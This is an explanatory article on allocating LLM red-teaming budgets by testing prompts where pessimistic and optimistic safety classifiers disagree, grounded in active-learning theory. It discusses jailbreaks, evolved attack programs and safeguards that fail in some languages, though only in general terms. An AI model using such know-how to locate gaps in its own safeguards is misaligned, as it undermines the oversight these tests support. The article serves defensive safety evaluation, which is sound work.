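# Focusing Red-Teaming Where Pessimistic and Optimistic Safety Estimates Disagree

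## Red-teaming budgets, safety classifiers and active learning

Red-teaming means searching for inputs that make an AI system behave unsafely. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, red-team them before release, sometimes with panels of people and increasingly with other models that write the attacks. A red team can't try every input that users might send, and each test takes money or someone's time, so the team has to choose which inputs to test.

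Suppose a team has collected 100,000 candidate prompts for a chatbot but can run and judge only 1,000 of them. It also has two safety classifiers, models that sort prompts into safe and unsafe. The strict classifier flags 12,000 of the candidates as unsafe. The lenient one flags 3,000, all of them among the 12,000. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include about 880 that both classifiers label safe, 30 that both label unsafe, and only 90 of the 9,000 on which they disagree. One proposal is to choose all 1,000 from those 9,000, because each test there shows which classifier is wrong, while testing a prompt that both label safe will probably confirm the label and teach the team little.

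The strict classifier is the pessimistic estimate, which labels an input unsafe unless the evidence shows it is safe. The lenient classifier is the optimistic estimate, which labels an input safe unless the evidence shows it is unsafe. The 9,000 contested prompts are the disagreement region, and the 88,000 that both classifiers label safe are the agreed-safe region. Whether two classifiers meet these definitions depends on how the team built them, because a strict setting alone doesn't guarantee that a classifier flags every input the evidence hasn't shown to be safe.

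Developers already publish such pairs. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a safety classifier, from the makers of Alibaba's Qwen models, that sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe and its loose mode counts them as safe, so the two modes disagree on exactly those prompts.

### What a test consists of, and what it costs

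In each test, the team sends a prompt to the target model, the AI system under test, and a judge labels the response safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the prompt counts as a failure. A content filter should flag a request for bomb-making instructions, but if the target model refuses to help, the prompt does not count as a failure. A classifier that picks tests therefore has to predict how the target model will respond, which is a different task from recognising a harmful prompt.

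The judge can be a person or a program. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa et al., 2025) compares the usual options. Keyword lists are easy to control but miss harm expressed in unexpected wording. Small text classifiers take little compute to run, but they must be trained on examples of each kind of harm. A language model with grading instructions is quick to set up, though slow to run and sometimes poor in specialised fields such as finance. Human reviewers handle subtle cases best, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree about what counts as a successful attack.

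Even a good judge's label covers only one response to a prompt. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) evolved attack programs against several models and then reran the successful prompts. Only about 29 percent worked a second time on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and about 43 percent on its o4-mini, because the models' responses vary from run to run.

A red-teaming budget covers candidate prompts, queries to the target model, and labels, and the split among them depends heavily on the set-up. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) used by seven automated red-teaming methods. Planning and writing the prompts accounted for 88 to 96 percent of the total, and judging took at most 5 percent. In contrast, judging took 54 to 72 percent of the roughly $116 that Gautam and colleagues spent, and generating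 prompts cost almost nothing. The two results are compatible because Xing and colleagues counted tokens regardless of price and used a single small classifier as judge, whereas Gautam and colleagues counted dollars and had three large commercial models grade every response.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) considers a red team choosing between a cheap prompt generator and a better one whose prompts cost 10 to 100 times as much. At ten times the price, the budget for 50,000 cheap prompts buys 5,000 better ones, and the team has to forecast which batch will contain the most dangerous prompt.

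*Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that 10,000 queries to an agent running on a model such as GPT-5 cost more than $100, or over a cent each. Label prices vary much more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid 8.3 cents per human label and about a tenth of a cent per language-model label to classify German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) use Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study to estimate a cost of $1.30–$1.55 per human sample. Crowdworkers in that study also wrote the attacks, so the figure covers more than labeling.

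Whether a limit of 1,000 tests makes sense depends on these prices. At a tenth of a cent each, labels for all 100,000 candidates would cost $100, less than the queries, and the team might do better to test everything. At 8.3 cents they would cost $8,300, and probably more for chatbot responses, most of which are far longer than the TikTok comments, whose median length was 14 words. At $1.30 they would cost $130,000. Choosing tests carefully is worthwhile when people judge the responses or when the target model is expensive to run. Cheap labels also favored labeling everything in the TikTok study, where Hakimi and colleagues got better classifiers by having a language model label the whole pool than by training on the human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost.

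In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, and theorists count only the labels. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, defines label complexity as the number of calls to a labelling oracle, an idealised source that labels any input on request. In red-teaming, one such call combines a query to the target model with a verdict from the judge. Generating candidate prompts is not counted, and *Activized Learning* (2011) gives the usual reason, that unlabelled examples are "inexpensive and available in abundance". This assumption suits a team with a large log of user prompts, but it fits the methods in Xing and colleagues' comparison poorly, because halving the number of tests would cut the token bill by only 2 to 6 percent if the team still had to generate every candidate.

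### Classifiers and their errors

A safety classifier produces a false positive when it calls a safe input unsafe, and a false negative when it calls an unsafe input safe. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on one such classifier, reports false positives on harmless prompts that used "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. For a red team, a false positive may waste a test, while a false negative can leave a failure undiscovered until a user runs into it.

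Most classifiers produce a score or a grade, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the cut-off at which an input counts as unsafe. Lowering it catches more unsafe inputs but also flags more safe ones. *ReasoningShield* (2025) describes a classifier with a middle grade, "potentially harmful", which the user can count as unsafe or as safe. Counting it as safe raised precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, from 0.830 to 0.964 on one benchmark. This choice also lowers recall, the share of unsafe items that the classifier catches.

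No single threshold is right everywhere, because people draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. On Aegis, a set of labelled prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale to 100.) On ToxicChat, another such set, loose mode scored higher, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict. Judges have thresholds as well, so a red team has to choose a rubric before it knows which outputs count as unsafe. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved four language-model judges from a strict rubric to a lenient one, between 32 and 70.5 percent of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

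The error rate of a classifier *h* is the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from some distribution, written P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) for an input *x* with true label *y*. The choice of distribution matters a great deal in safety work, because the same classifier might err on 1 in 100 everyday questions and on 1 in 3 prompts from people trying to break the system.

A hypothesis class is the set of classifiers a learner can choose from. A simple one for safety consists of every rule of the form "call the prompt unsafe if its risk score exceeds *t*". The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The risk-score class has VC dimension 1. It can label any one prompt either way, but no threshold makes a prompt with a score of 0.3 unsafe and one with a score of 0.6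 safe. Classes with a higher VC dimension can fit more complex patterns of failure, but they generally need more labels.

### Passive and active learning

In passive learning, the learner draws examples at random and has all of them labelled. Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), in *Binary Classification*, a set of lecture notes, show how many labels that takes when the class is finite and one of its members makes no mistakes. To reach an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

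n ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

labels, where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. Take 1,000 possible thresholds on a risk score, a target error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence. The formula gives about 990 labels, which is nearly the team's entire budget.

Most of those labels are redundant. If the class contains a perfect rule, then once the team knows that a prompt with a score of 0.4 is safe, every prompt with a lower score must be safe too. An active learner can repeatedly test a prompt in the middle of the range that is still uncertain, halving that range each time, so it needs only about ten labels.

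The lecture notes attribute the general version of this idea to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. Their algorithm keeps a version space, the set of candidate classifiers consistent with every label so far. Inputs arrive one at a time. If all the remaining classifiers agree on an input, the algorithm uses their shared answer without requesting a label. If any two disagree, it requests the label and discards every classifier that got it wrong. The red-teaming proposal has the same form, with two classifiers in place of the whole version space. However, Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's algorithm can safely skip labeling inputs the classifiers agree on because it assumes the version space always contains a perfect classifier, and nobody can guarantee that one of two safety classifiers is perfect.

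### Three things a budget can buy

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner wanted an accurate classifier. A red team may also want one, for instance to filter inputs to the target model, in which case it needs to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. It may instead want to find as many distinct failures as it can so that developers can fix them. Or it may need to know how often failures occur so that someone can decide whether the rate is low enough for release.

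Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, treat active search and active surveying as separate mathematical problems. In active search, the score is the number of targets found, where a target is any member of the class of interest (here, a failure). Active surveying aims to minimize the variance of the estimated number of targets in the whole pool. Garnett and colleagues point out that a learner can do very well at either task and still have a model that is wrong about large parts of the input space.

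Red-teaming complicates both the count of failures and their frequency. A plain count rewards a hundred near-copies of one attack, so Gautam and colleagues gave only 60 percent of their score to the success rate and split the rest among diversity, novelty and coverage. Red teams most often report frequency as the attack success rate, which Purpura and colleagues define as successful attacks divided by attempts. This rate depends on the attacks as much as on the model. In the *AutoRISE* experiments, GPT-4.1 gave harmful responses to none of the prompts in AdvBench, an older public collection, and to 87 percent of a set that the researchers had evolved against it and three other models. Neither number measures how often ordinary users would encounter a failure.

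A small example shows how far the goals can pull apart. The team has one test left and three independent groups of untested prompts:

- a single rewording of a known jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards), with a 95 percent chance of working;
- 200 translated requests, 100 in each of two languages, where the team knows that the safeguards fail completely in one language and hold in the other, but has no idea which is which;
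- 60 prompts from one template, which either all work or all fail to work, with a 20 percent chance that they work.

| Prompt to test | Chance of finding a failure | Expected labelling errors removed | Variance of the failure count removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rewording | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One translated request | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |
| One template prompt | 0.20 | 12 | 576 |

A team should test the rewording if it wants to find one more failure. If it wants to know which inputs are unsafe, it should test a translated request, because the result determines the labels of all 200 inputs in the two languages. That test doesn't help count failures, because exactly 100 of those inputs are unsafe whatever the result. To improve the count, the team should test the template, which accounts for either 0 or 60 failures.

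Even when the only goal is to find failures, testing the likeliest prompt first is not always best if more than one test remains. Garnett and colleagues give an example with three inputs and two tests. Two of the inputs share a label and have, say, a 40 percent chance of being failures, while the third is independent of them and has a 50 percent chance. Starting with the third input finds 0.9 failures on average. Starting with one of the linked pair finds 1.1, because if it is a failure, the other is certain to be one too, and if it is not, the team can still test the third.

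The disagreement rule takes none of this into account. Suppose the strict classifier flags every prompt with more than a 10 percent chance of failure and the lenient one flags only those above 90 percent. Both flag the rewording, so a team that tests only where the classifiers disagree will never run the prompt most likely to cause a failure. The classifiers disagree on both the translated requests and the template, but the rule doesn't rank these tests, even though one is best for learning the boundary and the other for estimating the rate.

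## How pessimistic and optimistic estimates are built

If the strict and lenient classifiers both wrongly call a dangerous prompt safe, that prompt falls outside the disagreement region, and red-teamers following the rule never test it. The rule therefore depends on the truth lying between the two estimates. Researchers have built such pairs of estimates in at least four ways, and each requires different conditions to keep the truth between them.

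### Surviving classifiers

The oldest construction starts from a hypothesis class and the labels collected so far. Write *h*(*x*) = 1 if classifier *h* calls input *x* unsafe and *h*(*x*) = 0 if it calls *x* safe, and let *V* be the version space, the classifiers that fit every label. The pessimistic estimate *P* calls an input unsafe if any classifier in *V* does. The optimistic estimate *O* calls it unsafe only if all of them do:

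P(x) = max h(x) over all h in V

O(x) = min h(x) over all h in V

The two estimates disagree on *x* when P(x) = 1 and O(x) = 0. The pessimistic estimate P(x) is 1 exactly when some classifier in *V* labels *x* unsafe, and the optimistic estimate O(x) is 0 exactly when some classifier in *V* labels *x* safe. The estimates therefore disagree exactly when two classifiers in *V* disagree about *x*. If the true rule is in *V*, its label for an input can't be below the minimum or above the maximum, so the truth lies between the estimates on every input.

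Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, call this set of inputs the region of uncertainty. They point out that the error of any classifier in *V* is also at most the probability that an input falls in this region, because the classifier can be wrong only there. If the 9,000 contested prompts among the team's 100,000 candidates were such a region, any classifier in *V* would mislabel at most 9 percent of the candidates.

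The two estimates are easy to build when a single threshold on a risk score separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Suppose a prompt with a score of 0.4 was safe and one with a score of 0.7 was unsafe. The threshold must lie between them, so the pessimistic estimate flags everything above 0.4, the optimistic estimate flags everything from 0.7 up, and the team should test prompts with scores in between. In this case, the two most extreme thresholds consistent with the results are enough to identify every score on which the estimates disagree.

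Most classes aren't so tidy. Suppose the team knows that a chatbot's safeguards fail in exactly one of five languages, and its tests have cleared English. Four classifiers survive:

| Classifier | Hausa | Quechua | Thai | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in Hausa | unsafe | safe | safe | safe |
| Fails in Quechua | safe | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Fails in Thai | safe | safe | unsafe | safe |
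| Fails in Welsh | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Pessimistic estimate | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Optimistic estimate | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The pessimistic and optimistic estimates disagree on all four languages, while any two of the surviving classifiers disagree on only two. A team that picked the Hausa and Quechua classifiers and tested only where they differ would never test Thai or Welsh, even though both classifiers fit every label the team had. With a hundred languages, any two classifiers would still disagree on only two. The team knows that the safeguards fail somewhere but not everywhere, so neither estimate is a member of the class. To obtain the estimates, the team has to combine the predictions of all the surviving classifiers instead of picking two good ones.

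Nobody can list every neural network that fits the labelled examples. Cohn and colleagues considered storing only the most specific and most general ones, but noted David Haussler's earlier result that even their number can grow exponentially with the size of the training set. They instead used two networks, together called an SG-net, after "specific" and "general". Both train on the labelled examples. One also trains on random background inputs labelled negative (here, safe), so that it classifies as little as unsafe as the real labels allow, while the other trains on background inputs labelled positive to push it towards classifying as much as unsafe as possible. To keep the invented labels from outweighing the real ones, the algorithm lowers the background learning rate as the network's error on the real examples falls. The learner then requests labels only where the two networks disagree,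 adds the new examples to the training set and trains again.

Atlas, Cohn and colleagues acknowledge in *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling* that a single pair of this kind captures only a subset of the true region. They therefore request labels in small batches. Each batch rules out the current networks, and retraining moves them to other extreme solutions, so over many rounds the pair can cover regions it missed at first. In the language example, this means dropping the Hausa and Quechua classifiers once both tests come back safe and drawing a new pair from the remaining classifiers.

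Cohn and colleagues tried the method on a problem that resembles safety testing, predicting which load settings keep an electrical power system secure. With 2,500 labeled examples, 2,000 of them chosen in one round by the SG-net, the error rate was 4.21 percent, compared with 4.82 percent when the examples were chosen at random. The gain was modest, but with only one round, the pair of networks could not move on to new areas of disagreement.

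They also tested a simpler shortcut, closer to what a red team might do with an off-the-shelf safety classifier. The learner trains one network and treats outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. Setting a strict and a lenient threshold on one classifier's score produces the same kind of band. In one run, the positive region, which corresponds to the unsafe region here, consisted of two separate triangles, and the first random sample missed one of them. The network confidently classified the missed area as negative, so ten rounds of queries all went to the edges of the other triangle and never found the missed one. The band includes only inputs that this one network scores as uncertain, while the version space also includes networks that fit the same labels but confidently classify the missed area as positive.

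The class can also be too flexible. The classifiers that fit the results so far will then disagree about almost every untested input, and Cohn and colleagues warn that the disagreement region can cover nearly the whole domain until the learner has already learned the rule well. A large language model fine-tuned as a classifier could probably fit almost any labelling of 1,000 prompts. A version space containing every classifier that fits the 1,000 labels would leave nearly all the other 99,000 prompts contested, so testing in the disagreement region would differ little from testing at random. Any smaller region comes from preferring some classifiers over others, such as those with simple rules, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that preference.

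A single wrong label can also permanently remove the true rule from *V*. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) keeps every classifier with an error rate of at most ν on the labelled sample. With 1,000 labels and ν at 3 percent, a classifier is kept if it contradicts at most 30 of them. Where all the remaining classifiers agree, their answer matches that of the best classifier in the class, provided the best one also contradicts at most 30 labels. Setting ν too low removes the best classifier, but raising ν enlarges the disagreement region.

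### Classifiers that rarely err in one direction

Without noise, the version space also gives a classifier that never errs, because it answers only where all the survivors agree. According to *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener showed that no other classifier with this guarantee can answer more often. *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, by Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, requires less certainty and drops the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule ("agnostic" means that the learner assumes nothing about how the labels arise).

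They train two classifiers with opposite priorities. A positive-reliable classifier makes almost no false positives. If "positive" means unsafe, it calls an input unsafe only on strong evidence, so it serves as the optimistic estimate. A negative-reliable classifier makes almost no false negatives, and serves as the pessimistic one. Kanade and Thaler (2014), in *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, state the definition compactly. A positive-reliable learner must, with high probability, output a classifier that meets two conditions:

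- its false-positive rate is at most ε;
- its false-negative rate is at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class with no false positives at all.

When the class contains a much better classifier, the second condition rules out the trivial solution of calling everything safe. Swapping the two error types gives the definition of negative-reliable learning.

To train the optimistic estimate with an ordinary learning algorithm, Kalai and colleagues change the labels. They leave every safe label alone and keep each unsafe label with probability 1/2 + ε/4, turning the rest into safe ones. At ε = 0.1, about 47 percent of the unsafe labels become safe. Calling a truly unsafe input unsafe is now wrong nearly half the time, so missing it costs little extra, while flagging a safe input is still always wrong. Apart from a constant, a classifier's error on the altered labels is

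false-positive rate + (ε/2) × false-negative rate

so at ε = 0.1 a false positive counts 20 times as much as a false negative. The price is accuracy. The learning algorithm has to come within ε²/2 of the best possible error on the altered labels, which at ε = 0.1 means within half a percentage point.

Kalai and colleagues then combine the two classifiers, returning their shared label when they agree and "unknown" when they don't. They run each learner with an error allowance of ε/4. The combination can wrongly return "unsafe" only where the optimistic classifier makes a false positive, and wrongly return "safe" only where the pessimistic one makes a false negative, so its total error is at most ε/2. They also prove that its accuracy is within ε of the best error-free combination the class allows.

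The answer is unknown in the disagreement region and on some inputs where the classifiers conflict in the reverse direction, with the optimistic one predicting unsafe and the pessimistic one predicting safe. On each of these inputs, one classifier has made the error it was trained to avoid, so these inputs also have a total probability of at most ε/2.

All of these guarantees are averages over the distribution of inputs, so the choice of ε is critical when failures are rare. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 candidates are failures and the team sets ε at 1 percent. A classifier that labels every input safe has a false-negative rate of 0.5 percent, because the rate is defined as missed failures divided by all inputs. It qualifies as both the pessimistic and the optimistic estimate, so the disagreement region is empty. To get any protection, the team needs to set ε well below the failure rate, which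 it usually doesn't know.

The theory allows the same input to receive different labels at different times, as happens when a target model's responses vary. If a prompt draws an unsafe response in 30 percent of runs, a classifier with no false positives can't label it unsafe, and one with no false negatives can't label it safe. The best pair of classifiers therefore leaves it unknown, however many tests are run. Kalai and colleagues offer a tolerant version in which the user chooses acceptable rates for both kinds of error. A red team could instead redefine the label, such as by counting a prompt as unsafe if any of ten responses is unsafe. The 30 percent prompt would then be labeled unsafe about 97 percent of the time, but each label would require ten times as many queries.

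One-sided learning can take much less computation than learning to minimise total error. The comparison is clearest for halfspaces, classifiers that compare a weighted sum of an input's features with a cut-off. Earlier work showed that, for a single halfspace and Gaussian (bell-curve) inputs, the time and data needed for one-sided learning grow with the number of features *d* roughly as *d* raised to a multiple of ln(1/ε). For ordinary agnostic learning, a broad family of algorithms needs an exponent that grows as 1/ε². At ε = 1 percent, these exponents are about 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constants. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-sided result to combinations of halfspaces and to inputs that are only loosely Gaussian.

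The algorithm gives the pessimistic estimate for a class that calls an input unsafe only when it passes several cut-offs at once, and the optimistic estimate for a class in which passing any one cut-off is enough. A red team needs both estimates from the same class. It would also have to check that the Gaussian assumption holds for the numerical features it extracts from prompts.

### Bounds on a predicted failure score

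A third method predicts a score for each input, such as how harmful the target model's response will be on a scale from 0 to 10, with a margin of error. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts an input's score from the scores of similar inputs and gives a larger standard deviation when no similar input has been scored. For a predicted score μ and standard deviation σ, the lower bound is μ − βσ and the upper bound is μ + βσ, where the user chooses β.

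Suppose a response counts as unsafe if its score reaches a threshold θ. Under the pessimistic estimate, an input is unsafe if its upper bound reaches θ. Under the optimistic estimate, it is unsafe only if its lower bound does. The two estimates disagree exactly when the lower bound is below θ and the upper bound is at or above it. In statistics, level-set estimation is the task of finding all the inputs above a threshold. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) mentions an application close to red-teaming: finding the conditions, such as image brightness or camera angle, under which a trained vision model stays above a required accuracy.

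Bounds also allow a ranking within the disagreement region, which a plain pair of classifiers doesn't provide. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, describe a widely used score, the straddle, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearer of the two bounds:

min(upper bound − θ, θ − lower bound) = βσ − |μ − θ|

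It is positive when the bounds lie on opposite sides of the threshold, and the learner queries the input with the highest value. With the threshold at 5, two prompts might look like this:

| Prompt | Predicted harm μ | Standard deviation σ | Straddle with β = 1 | Straddle with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 3.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

With β = 1, prompt B counts as safe under both estimates and the learner tests prompt A, whose value is already fairly certain, but with β = 2 it tests B. Inatsu and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation with 20 queries. At β = 1 the learner sampled only where the predicted value was close to the threshold, while at β = 10 it spread its queries almost evenly, largely regardless of the threshold. Their method draws β at random in each round, with an average of about 1.25, so that no single value has to be chosen.

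Other rules can keep a learner testing inputs near the threshold for longer. A learner might query the input whose side of the threshold is least certain, the one with the largest σ/|μ − θ|. That ratio is 3 for prompt A and 0.83 for B. Even if repeated tests of A cut its standard deviation to 0.1, its ratio would be 1 and the learner would choose it again. Ngo and colleagues prevent this by never letting the denominator fall below a small number *e*. With *e* at 0.5, prompt A's ratio starts at 0.6, so the learner chooses B instead. At the end, their algorithm sorts inputs into above, below and unclassified, and they prove that, with high probability, the true score of an unclassified input is within 2*e* of the threshold. A red team may be content to leave such borderline cases unclassified if distances on its harm scale are meaningful. If the judge gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe,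 the team has no harm score to observe and needs a variant of the method for yes-or-no results, which Inatsu and colleagues credit to Letham and others.

The truth lies between the two estimates as long as every true score lies between its bounds. Guaranteeing this for many inputs at once requires a large β. A team with 100,000 candidates that wants 95 percent confidence needs a β of about 5.5 in the first round and 7.6 by the thousandth, according to a formula that Inatsu and colleagues quote from an earlier algorithm. At 5.5, prompt B's bounds would extend past both ends of the 10-point scale. In practice, people choose smaller values, which make the disagreement region useful but lose the guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the model measures similarity correctly, so similar prompts must produce similarly harmful responses. Jailbreaks violate this assumption because they work by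 making a small change in wording that produces a very different response.

Engineers use the same bounds to keep machines out of trouble while they learn. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, give each possible decision an unknown safety score and require it to be zero or more. (The scale now runs the other way, with high scores safe.) Their algorithm, GoOSE, starts from a few decisions known to be safe and assumes a limit *L* on how fast the score can change with distance. From these it maintains two sets:

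- the pessimistic safe set contains a decision *x* if some decision *z* already in the set has a lower bound of at least *L* times the distance from *z* to *x*;
- the optimistic safe set uses the upper bound of *z* in the same way, less a small allowance for noise.

Suppose the safety score of *z* is between 2 and 5, *L* is 1 and the allowance is 0.5. Everything within a distance of 2 from *z* is certainly safe, and everything within 4.5 is possibly safe. Between those distances, the score of *z* alone doesn't settle whether a decision is safe. For robots, GoOSE also checks that the robot can reach each decision and return without passing through danger. This check has no counterpart in single-prompt tests, because each conversation starts afresh.

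GoOSE may evaluate only decisions in the pessimistic safe set. When another algorithm proposes a decision in the undecided ring, GoOSE tests certified decisions that give information about the proposal's safety until it can certify the proposal or rule it out. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to robots whose movements are partly random, such as a rover skidding on sand. The method still needs a safe starting set and still does not allow unsafe steps along the way.

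An offline red team doesn't have this restriction, because an unsafe response in a test environment harms nobody. The team can run a doubtful prompt instead of inferring its safety from similar prompts known to be harmless. It can borrow the two safe sets from this work but should drop the rule for choosing tests, which would limit the team to the prompts least likely to cause a failure. The restriction would apply again if the team tested an agent with access to real bank accounts or live servers.

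### Strict and loose guard models

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the Qwen Team used strict and loose models to find controversial examples for its guard model, or safety classifier. The team had over 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, but few were marked controversial. It split the data into two halves and trained models on each half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some tended to predict "unsafe" (strict) and others "safe" (loose). It then applied each model to the half it had not been trained on, and marked an example as controversial when the strict and loose predictions conflicted.

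The document is inconsistent about which mixture makes a model strict. It reports a preliminary experiment in which doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive and moved some borderline cases from unsafe to safe. A few lines later, it says the strict models were trained on extra safe examples and the loose ones on extra unsafe examples. The preliminary finding agrees with the label-changing method of Kalai and colleagues, where more safe labels make a classifier less likely to call anything unsafe, so the later description probably has the two mixtures swapped.

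Reweighting moves the boundary, but unlike the SG-net's background inputs, it doesn't search for classifiers that fit the labels and differ elsewhere. The strict and loose models were trained on examples from the same half of the data, with labels mostly from other Qwen models, so nothing in the construction forces them to disagree on a kind of attack that the data lacked. The released product is a single model, trained after a final round of label cleaning to output safe, controversial or unsafe. Its strict and loose modes differ where it predicts "controversial", which makes them more like two thresholds on one score than two independent estimates.

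The published F1 scores aren't enough to tell whether the truth lies between the two modes. If strict mode catches every unsafe prompt in ToxicChat, as a true pessimistic estimate would, the largest model's F1 of 68.9 means that about 47 percent of the prompts it flagged were safe. If loose mode never flags a safe prompt in Aegis, as a true optimistic estimate wouldn't, its F1 of 76.0 means that it missed about 39 percent of the unsafe ones. Both results would be acceptable for a pair meant to bracket the truth, but a strict mode that flagged fewer safe prompts and missed some unsafe ones could have the same F1. A red team needs the share of unsafe inputs that strict mode labels safe and the share of safe inputs that loose mode labels unsafe.

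### Harmful prompts and failing prompts

Even if the pessimistic and optimistic estimates perfectly bracketed how harmful a prompt's content is, they would not bracket the target model's failures. Qwen3Guard flags a prompt for raising a harmful topic or trying to elicit something unsafe, but it flags a response for actually delivering harmful information. A well-trained target model often responds safely to a flagged prompt. When the Qwen Team wanted unsafe responses to train on, it found that safety-trained models "rarely generate unsafe output" and used base models, which haven't had safety training, to write them.

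Strict and loose mode should both flag a plain request for bomb-making instructions, so the disagreement rule skips it. Both estimates then count the prompt as a failure, which is wrong if the target model refuses. If the model complies, the team has skipped a serious failure because the classifiers agreed about the prompt, not the model's response. The modes may disagree on other prompts only because people disagree about whether the topic is acceptable, and the target model may handle all of those prompts well.

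The choice between strict and loose modes also seems to matter less for judging responses than for judging prompts. For the smallest Qwen3Guard model, the two modes' F1 scores differed by up to 13.9 points across seven English prompt sets, but by at most 2.4 points across seven English response sets. Two modes can have similar scores and still give different verdicts, but the smaller difference on responses suggests that much of the disagreement over prompts is about what people might do with an answer, which a judge can partly resolve by reading the answer.

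The team can apply the first three constructions to failures by using test results from the target model as labels. It can build the version space, the reliable pair or the Gaussian process from these labels, and include a guard model's output as an input feature. The team then has to run tests to get the first batch of labels, which it would not need to do with a ready-made guard model. The labels also apply only to the version of the target model that was tested. After an update, a prompt that used to cause a failure may be safe, or a safe prompt may cause a failure, so the old results no longer guarantee that the truth lies between the estimates.

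## Label savings when safety labels are reliable

If the truth lies between the pessimistic and optimistic estimates on every input, a team loses nothing by testing only where the two estimates disagree. The number of labels saved depends on how fast the disagreement region shrinks as results come in. Theorists have worked out these savings most fully for labels that are always correct. Red teams rarely have such labels, and noise reduces the savings, so the figures below are best cases.

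### The CAL algorithm

The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, draws inputs at random, requests a label only when the remaining classifiers disagree on an input, and discards the classifiers that got it wrong. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, analyse a version that stops after a fixed number of labels and returns any remaining classifier.

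As long as the true rule is among the surviving rules, the labels that CAL skips would eliminate none of them. After 5,000 inputs, CAL therefore has the same version space as a passive learner that labelled all 5,000.

The argument fails if the class contains no perfect classifier. Suppose the class consists of thresholds on a risk score, but a few low-scoring prompts in a rare dialect also draw unsafe responses. Once CAL has ruled out the lowest thresholds, all the remaining ones classify those prompts as safe, so CAL never tests them and would probably never detect that no threshold fits the data. A passive learner would eventually draw one of those prompts and detect the problem.

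### Ten labels or three thousand

Suppose a threshold separates safe inputs from unsafe ones, and the team has converted the scores to percentiles, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The team wants a threshold that mislabels at most 1 input in 1,000.

Binary search halves the uncertain range with each test, so ten tests narrow the possible thresholds to an interval of width 1/1,024. Any threshold in that interval is accurate enough.

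A passive learner might set its threshold at the lowest score labelled unsafe. This is accurate enough if at least one labelled score falls within 0.001 above the true threshold. The chance that none of *n* random scores does is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at *n* = 2,995. For every threshold consistent with the labels to be accurate enough, as binary search guarantees, the learner needs a labelled score within 0.001 on each side of the true threshold, which takes about 3,700 labels in total.

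CAL labels the first contested input that turns up, which may be anywhere in the remaining interval, rather than aiming for the midpoint. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) show in their course notes, *Active Learning*, that this adds few labels. Half of these random labels land in the middle half of the interval, and each of those removes at least a quarter of it, so the interval still shrinks exponentially. If the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere, CAL needs about 15 labels on average to reach an error of 0.001, and 21 or fewer in about 95 percent of runs.

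CAL still has to look at thousands of inputs to find those 15. It would label about 16 out of 3,700 random inputs. By the thousandth input, the chance that the next one is contested has fallen to 0.2 percent.

Most of this saving comes from recomputing the disagreement region after every label, which a red team with two fixed classifiers does not do. Suppose the strict and lenient classifiers are two thresholds with 9 percent of the inputs between them, like the 9,000 contested prompts among the team's 100,000. Testing at random in this fixed band takes about 270 labels to reach an error of 0.001 with 95 percent confidence. This is far fewer than 3,000, but CAL would need only about ten from the same starting point. Halving the target error would double the 270 but add only one or two labels for CAL. When recomputing takes a lot of computation, Cohn and colleagues suggest labeling in batches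 and updating the region after each batch. Smaller batches use labels more efficiently, with diminishing returns.

### The disagreement coefficient

Thresholds are an easy case because nearly correct thresholds disagree about very few inputs. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced the disagreement coefficient, which measures the extent to which other hypothesis classes share this property.

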